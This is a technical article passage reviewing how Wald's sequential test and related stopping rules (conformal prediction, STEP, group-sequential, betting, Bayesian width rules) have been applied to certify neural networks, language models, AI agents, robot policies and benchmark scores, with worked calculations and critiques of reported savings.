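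Like Wald's test, conformal prediction needs calibration states that resemble those in operation. The data must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This is slightly weaker than independence, but a shift in the distribution violates it too. Low credibility can indicate unfamiliar states, but in these experiments credibility also fell sharply in regions where the network was correct.

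To combine the two methods, the tester can fix the network, the calibration set and the acceptance rule, and treat them as one classifier with a third answer, "rejected". Wald's test can then check how often this classifier accepts a wrong prediction with that particular calibration set. Certifying a limit of 0.01%, with hypotheses of 0.005% and 0.015% and both bounds at 1%, would take about 46,000 fresh states if it accepted no wrong predictions. A second test should limit the rejection rate, because a monitor that rejects everything would pass the first.

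## Later use on neural networks, AI agents and benchmarks

Since 2018, researchers have used Wald's test to check neural networks, language models and AI agents. Others have kept early stopping but replaced the likelihood ratio with a different rule, often because they wanted to compare two systems or estimate a score rather than decide whether one system meets a required level.

### Properties of neural networks

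Pham, Li and Sun (2020) built *SOCRATES*, a platform that checks whether a neural network has a given property, defined by a condition on the input and a condition on the output. A robustness property, for example, might be that the network gives a particular image the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program draws random inputs that meet the first condition and scores each one 1 if the output meets the second. It then runs the test in the form that Phan and colleagues used, with hypotheses at θ + δ and θ − δ.

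These samples need no true labels, so each requires only one run of the network. With θ = 99%, the program finished 2,494 tests in about 44 minutes. But a pass shows only that the network is consistent, not that it is correct, because a network that gave every image the same label would pass any robustness test.

One example is a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. For a certain range of distances and speeds, the network must never choose the first of its five outputs. With θ = 95%, δ = 0.5 points and both error bounds at 5%, the network passed after 300 samples. Under these settings, a network passes after 280 samples if none of them violates the rule, and after 300 if exactly one does. So unless 300 is a rounded figure, the test had already found an input that breaks the rule. Pham and colleagues point out that a pass doesn't prove the network always follows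 the rule, and their separate search program found a violation in less than a second.

The search program found a counterexample in 1,002 of the 2,494 tasks (the paper's text has 992, but its table adds up to 1,002). With θ = 99%, Wald's test rejected only 214 tasks, so at least 788 passed despite a known counterexample. For one network that reads handwritten digits, the search found changes that fooled the network on 89 of 99 images, but all 99 passed Wald's test because random changes to hundreds of pixels almost never combine in a way that fools the network. A pass is therefore useful evidence that a network can handle random noise, but almost no evidence that it can withstand an attacker.

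### Language models

Unlike a trained classifier, a language model may give different answers to the same input, so both the choice of question and the model's answer are random. Wang (2026), in *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability*, defines a model's reliability as its probability of answering correctly, averaged over questions and answers. If the tester draws a fresh question each time and takes one answer to it, the scores are independent Bernoulli draws, and Wald's test applies unchanged.

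Wang measures how many tokens the test uses, tokens being the pieces of text that companies charge for when they provide language models. The expected total is the expected number of questions times the average number of tokens in a question and its answer. It grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the bound on both error probabilities, and with the inverse square of the gap between the two reliability levels. Wang also proves that, as ε approaches zero, no valid method can have a lower expected total to leading order, even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers.

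To keep both error probabilities strictly within ε, Wang sets the boundaries as if each bound were ε/2. The simpler boundaries 1/ε and ε give the same guarantee. For ε = 1%, Wang's choice requires about 15% more evidence than necessary. This doesn't affect the theorem, but a tester would need more samples.

*ConSol* (2025) uses the same test to decide when a model's repeated answers to a question agree well enough to stop sampling. This saves tokens but doesn't certify anything about the model.

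### AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, often using tools such as a search engine or a database. Developers frequently change an agent's instructions, tools or underlying model, and each change can make it worse. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's test to check whether an agent still succeeds often enough after a change.

The hypotheses are a success rate of at least θ and one of at most θ − δ, so δ here is the full width of the indifference region, not half of it. In Bhardwaj's example, θ = 90%, δ = 10 points, α = 5% and β = 10%. The agent fails if the likelihood ratio reaches 0.90/0.05 = 18 and passes if it drops to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1 = 2. An agent that always succeeds passes after 20 runs, because the ratio is still 0.107 after 19, and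 one that always fails is rejected after five, because the ratio is only 16 after four. Each failure delays a pass by about seven runs.

The indifference region lies below the required success rate, so the test protects the developer more than the user. An agent whose success rate has dropped from 90% to 85% still passes about half the time.

Bhardwaj says this test takes an average of 52 runs for an agent at 90% and 34 for one at 80%, but Wald's identity gives about 54 in both cases. He says a fixed-sample test needs 109 runs. The formula he cites gives 190, because it is meant for comparing two groups of results, but 109 is a fair figure for testing one agent, since a test that allows up to 16 failures in 109 runs has error probabilities of 4.3% and 9.9%. Wald's test therefore takes about half as many runs in this example, as it usually does at p0 and p1.

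The saving was larger in the experiments. Bhardwaj tested four language models on online shopping, customer support and programming tasks, with 25 repetitions for each of ten combinations of model and task type. Wald's test took 22 runs on average instead of a fixed 100, a saving of 78%. But every run succeeded, so every test ended at the smallest possible number of runs. The 78% figure therefore applies to an agent that never fails, and the saving would be much smaller for one whose success rate is exactly at the required level.

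The same results do not measure how well the test detects an agent that has got worse, because no agent's success rate fell. Bhardwaj reports that a different method, which compares features such as output length and tool use, detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time. He had not yet run his planned experiments with deliberately introduced faults, so it is hard to tell how many of the detected changes matter.

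Each test in AgentAssay also repeats one fixed task, so a pass for the request "My payment failed" is evidence about that request, not about customer support in general. To cover a range of requests, the tester would have to draw a new request for each run, as in Wang's setting.

Bhardwaj suggests shortening the test by starting the ratio from the results of an earlier version of the agent, but this weakens the error bound. If the old version succeeded in ten runs out of ten, the new one can pass after ten successes instead of 20. An agent that now succeeds only 80% of the time has an 11% chance of ten straight successes, compared with 1.2% for 20. Bhardwaj says that the bounds hold only if the old results describe the new version well, but the purpose of a regression test is to find out whether they do.

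### When a language model does the scoring

For open-ended tasks, testers often use a second language model as a judge, and it makes mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a model's failure rate exceeds a limit when the scores come from such a judge. It uses two properties of the judge: the share of true failures that it flags, t, and the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, u. If the true failure rate is r, the judge reports failures at the rate

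t · r + u · (1 − r).

The test in the paper uses a fixed sample and adjusts the limit for the judge's errors. The same correction works for Wald's test if t and u are known and the judge's mistakes are independent from run to run. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. In Bhardwaj's example, failure rates of 10% and 20% then look like 13.5% and 22%. These rates are closer together, and an agent at the required level needs about 85 runs on average instead of 54.

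The tester has to estimate t and u by comparing the judge with people, and errors in those estimates also affect the verdict. Without correction, an agent that meets the requirement exactly would appear to fail 13.5% of the time, and the test would reject it much more often than α allows.

### Comparing two robots

Robotics researchers often face the Navy's original problem of deciding which of two designs is better. A policy is the program that chooses a robot's movements. Testing one requires a person to reset the scene after each attempt, and comparisons commonly use only 10 to 60 attempts per policy. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed STEP, a sequential test for these comparisons, in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*

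Wald's test needs a single probability for each hypothesis. Here the null hypothesis is that the new policy is no better than the old one, which is true whether both succeed 10% of the time or 90% of the time. STEP therefore works from the two success counts. Before the experiment, a program computes whether the test should stop at each stage for each possible pair of counts. It makes the stopping regions as large as it can while keeping the chance of wrongly declaring a winner below α, whatever success rate the two policies share. The tester also chooses how to divide that risk between early and later stages. Using more of it early shortens easy comparisons.

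STEP has a fixed maximum number of attempts and no indifference region. If the evidence is still weak at that point, the test ends without a verdict. Snyder and colleagues accept this because two policies can always be so similar that no test of limited length can separate them reliably. STEP used up to 32% fewer attempts than earlier sequential methods, with the largest reductions in hard comparisons.

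In a later robotics study, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), sequential tests usually reached a decision well before the planned 1,000 samples. Giving partial credit for tasks that the robot only partly completed sometimes reduced the number of samples further. Partial credit requires a different test, because a likelihood ratio for zeros and ones can't use it.

### Checking after each batch

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues at IBM (2026) use a group-sequential test, a method common in medical trials. The tester collects results in batches and, after each batch, calculates how many standard errors separate two models. If the models were equally good, checking five times with the usual 5% cut-off of 1.96 standard errors would produce a false positive about 14% of the time. The team chose Pocock's method, which applies the same cut-off at every check and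 sets it higher when there are more checks. For five checks, the cut-off is about 2.41, which brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%.

This test doesn't need an indifference region. Its main guarantee is a limit on false positives over all the planned checks. A tester can also calculate a confidence interval that allows for the repeated checks, and stop when the interval lies entirely above or below a required level. But the method relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for a classifier that makes very few errors.

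Arviv and colleagues replayed stored answers from 206 vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The answers come from a public leaderboard with 31 benchmarks, of which the experiments use six, with about 14,400 questions in total. The team averaged the half-width of the 95% confidence interval over ten random orders of the questions:

| Half-width of the interval | Share of the questions needed |
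|---|---|
| 3 points | about 15% |
| 2.5 points | about 20% |
| 2 points | about 30% |
| 1.5 points | about 50% |

The headline 80% saving is for the second row, and most of it comes from accepting a wider interval rather than from stopping at the right moment. The width depends mainly on the number of questions, so a fixed random sample of about 2,900 questions would give a similar interval without a sequential test. Sequential checking helps more when the tester doesn't know beforehand how much data the decision will take.

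A better example is the team's comparison of 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models, in which each test stopped when the difference was statistically significant. If the models differed by more than two points, this usually saved at least 60% of the questions. If they differed by less than 1.2 points, the test typically ran through the whole benchmark. The sequential test separated 76% of all pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, but it could use up to twelve times as many questions on a difficult pair.

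In a third experiment, which is closer to certification, the team discarded any model as soon as it was clearly below 60 points and measured the rest to within two points. This took 30% of the questions across all models, compared with 50% without the early rejections. As with Wald's test on poor classifiers, much of the reduction came from rejecting bad models quickly.

### Betting against a score

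The monitor by Timans and colleagues works like a gambler who bets that the error rate is too high. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use one such gambler for every possible value of a model's accuracy. In the simplest version, the tester draws questions uniformly at random, and each answer multiplies the fortune for a candidate accuracy m by

1 + λ(z − m),

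where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the bet, chosen before the answer arrives. The tester rules out m when its fortune reaches 1/α, which happens with probability at most α if m is the true accuracy. The accuracies still in play form a confidence sequence.

Wald's test of m against r is the special case λ = (r − m)/(m(1 − m)), where r is what the gambler believes the accuracy to be. A correct answer then multiplies the fortune by r/m, and a wrong answer multiplies it by (1 − r)/(1 − m). If r is the true accuracy, this bet maximizes the average growth of the logarithm of the fortune.

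The size of the bet therefore reflects the gambler's guess about the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a tester wants to rule out an accuracy of 99.7% or less with α = 1%. A gambler who is certain that the classifier is perfect sets r = 100% and loses everything at the first mistake. This is equivalent to the crude test, which requires 1,533 samples without an error. A gambler who guesses 99.9% needs at least 2,298 correct answers but can keep betting after an error.

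Wald's test uses a guess of the classifier's accuracy that is fixed in advance, the second hypothesis. In the worked example, the test compares 99.8% with a guess of 99.6%. If the true accuracy is 99%, the test takes about 930 samples on average to fail the classifier, while the best possible bet against 99.8% would take about 570. A betting method can update the guess as answers arrive, although finding a good guess takes some samples. It needs no indifference region, but like the Darling–Robbins test, it can run forever if the true accuracy equals the required level.

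Hsu and Shekhar also use the results of older models to predict how likely the new one is to answer each question correctly, and then pick the questions that should shrink the interval fastest. Bad predictions make the interval shrink more slowly, but it stays valid because the fortunes still come from fair games.

The paper compares two kinds of fortune. The first adjusts the simple bet for the unequal chances of drawing each question. If some questions are very unlikely to come up, the gambler must bet cautiously, since a rare question could otherwise push the fortune below zero. The second is again a likelihood ratio. It compares the predicted chances of success on each question with the closest set of chances that averages m. If every question were equally hard and equally likely to come up, it would be Wald's ratio of r against m. It grows fastest when the predictions are right but is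 harmed more when they are wrong.

In simulations, no method of choosing questions was best in every setting, but drawing them uniformly at random was always competitive when combined with the first kind of fortune. Because the data were synthetic, the results don't show how much the older models' records would help in testing a real new model. They do suggest that someone testing a single classifier would lose little by using simple random sampling.

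### Bayesian stopping

A Bayesian tester starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a plausibility to each possible success rate before the test, and updates it with the results. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when the updated distribution is narrow enough. By default, the program uses a 97% credible interval, a range that holds 97% of the updated probability. In the experiments, it stopped once this interval was less than five percentage points wide. It can stop repeating a single question or stop testing a whole group of questions, and it models how much success rates vary between questions.

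Pilditch ran nine evaluations, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question. The program ran every attempt but recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping then would have removed 57% to 97% of the attempts, or 59% to 84% for questions scored right or wrong. Scores calculated from only the attempts before the stopping point differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most.

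This method has no indifference region and no limit on the rate of wrong verdicts. The program guarantees a narrow interval, but not that the interval will contain the true rate in a stated share of repetitions. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals with a nominal probability of 94% contained the true value only about 80% of the time. He acknowledges this difference, and it may be acceptable for describing a model's performance. But in certification, it leaves the tester unable to say how often a bad classifier would pass.

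The default settings also suit ordinary benchmarks better than they suit very accurate classifiers. With a flat prior and a simple model of independent answers, 68 correct answers in a row narrow the 97% interval to less than five percentage points. The interval runs from just above 95% to 100%, so it gives almost no information about whether the accuracy is 99.7%.

Pilditch added a safeguard to catch dangerous abilities that a model shows only occasionally. It applies only when the measured success rate is below 1%, so a tester looking for a classifier's rare mistakes should score each mistake as 1.

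The table compares these methods with Wald's test:

| Method | When it stops | Indifference region | Error it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | The likelihood ratio crosses a boundary | Required | Wrong passes and wrong fails outside the region |
| STEP | The success counts enter a stopping region, or the attempts run out | None, but it may give no verdict | Declaring the wrong winner |
| Group-sequential test | A difference is significant, or an interval is narrow enough | None | False positives over all planned checks |
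| Betting | The interval is narrow enough, or excludes the required level | None | The interval ever missing the true value |
| Bayesian width rule | The credible interval is narrow enough | None | None in the long-run sense |

### Close cases save little

Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on more efficient ways to evaluate language models. They conclude that how much testing can be saved by stopping early depends on the difficulty of the comparison, and that comparing two models of similar quality may require almost the full benchmark. The methods above all have this problem in some form. Wald's test takes longest inside the indifference region, STEP often ends without a decision, and the group-sequential test runs out of questions.

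When two scores are almost equal, the usual remedy is to treat small differences as unimportant. Arviv and colleagues repeated their comparison with an equivalence margin of two points, which let the test also stop once the difference was clearly smaller than that. Pairs with almost equal scores then needed far fewer questions. The margin resembles an indifference region, but with it the test can return a separate verdict of "equivalent". Wald's test would pass or fail a classifier in the indifference region more or less by chance.

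Because difficulty matters so much, the published percentage reductions in sample size can't be compared directly. Bhardwaj's 78% is relative to 100 runs, for agents that never failed. IBM's 80% is for a wide interval and is relative to the full benchmark, whose size wasn't chosen with that interval in mind. The 53% for Wald's test at p0 in the worked example is smaller, but it compares two tests with the same hypotheses and error bounds.

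Ling and colleagues also mention drawbacks that these percentages don't measure. Testing in stages can take longer, because the tester has to wait for each batch to finish before deciding on the next, whereas a fixed sample can run all at once. The tester should also keep a complete log of the questions and results so that others can reproduce the verdict.

### What a replay cannot show

The experiments by Arviv and colleagues and by Pilditch are replays, in which a program takes a complete set of existing answers and works out where the test would have stopped. Replays measure savings with little computation and separate the effect of stopping early from the randomness of a new run. They provide much weaker evidence that the verdicts are right.

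The shortened run is part of the full run, so their scores tend to agree even if both are far from the model's true success rate. Agreement becomes more likely as the test uses more of the question pool. After a random 55% of the pool, the margin of error for predicting the score on the whole pool is only about two thirds of the margin for new questions of the same kind. A user who cares about future questions needs the wider margin.

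The order of the questions is also artificial, because shuffling them makes the first few hundred representative of the rest. In a live test, they may arrive sorted by topic or difficulty, and a test that stops early would then cover only one part of the benchmark. Pilditch recommends shuffling, but the evaluation software that his program works with doesn't do it by default. Bhardwaj adds that during a live test, a provider may update the model or return a stored answer to a repeated question, which the test would wrongly count as new evidence.

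Repeated attempts at one question aren't independent samples. Pilditch's statistical model accounts for this, but Wald's test doesn't, so a tester who uses Wald's test should draw a new question for each attempt.

The size of the question pool limits what a tester can certify. One of the six benchmarks in the IBM experiments has 1,050 questions. Even a model that answered all of them correctly would not pass the test in the worked example, which needs at least 2,291 fresh samples. Asking the same questions again would not help, so the tester would have to write more questions or accept a wider indifference region.
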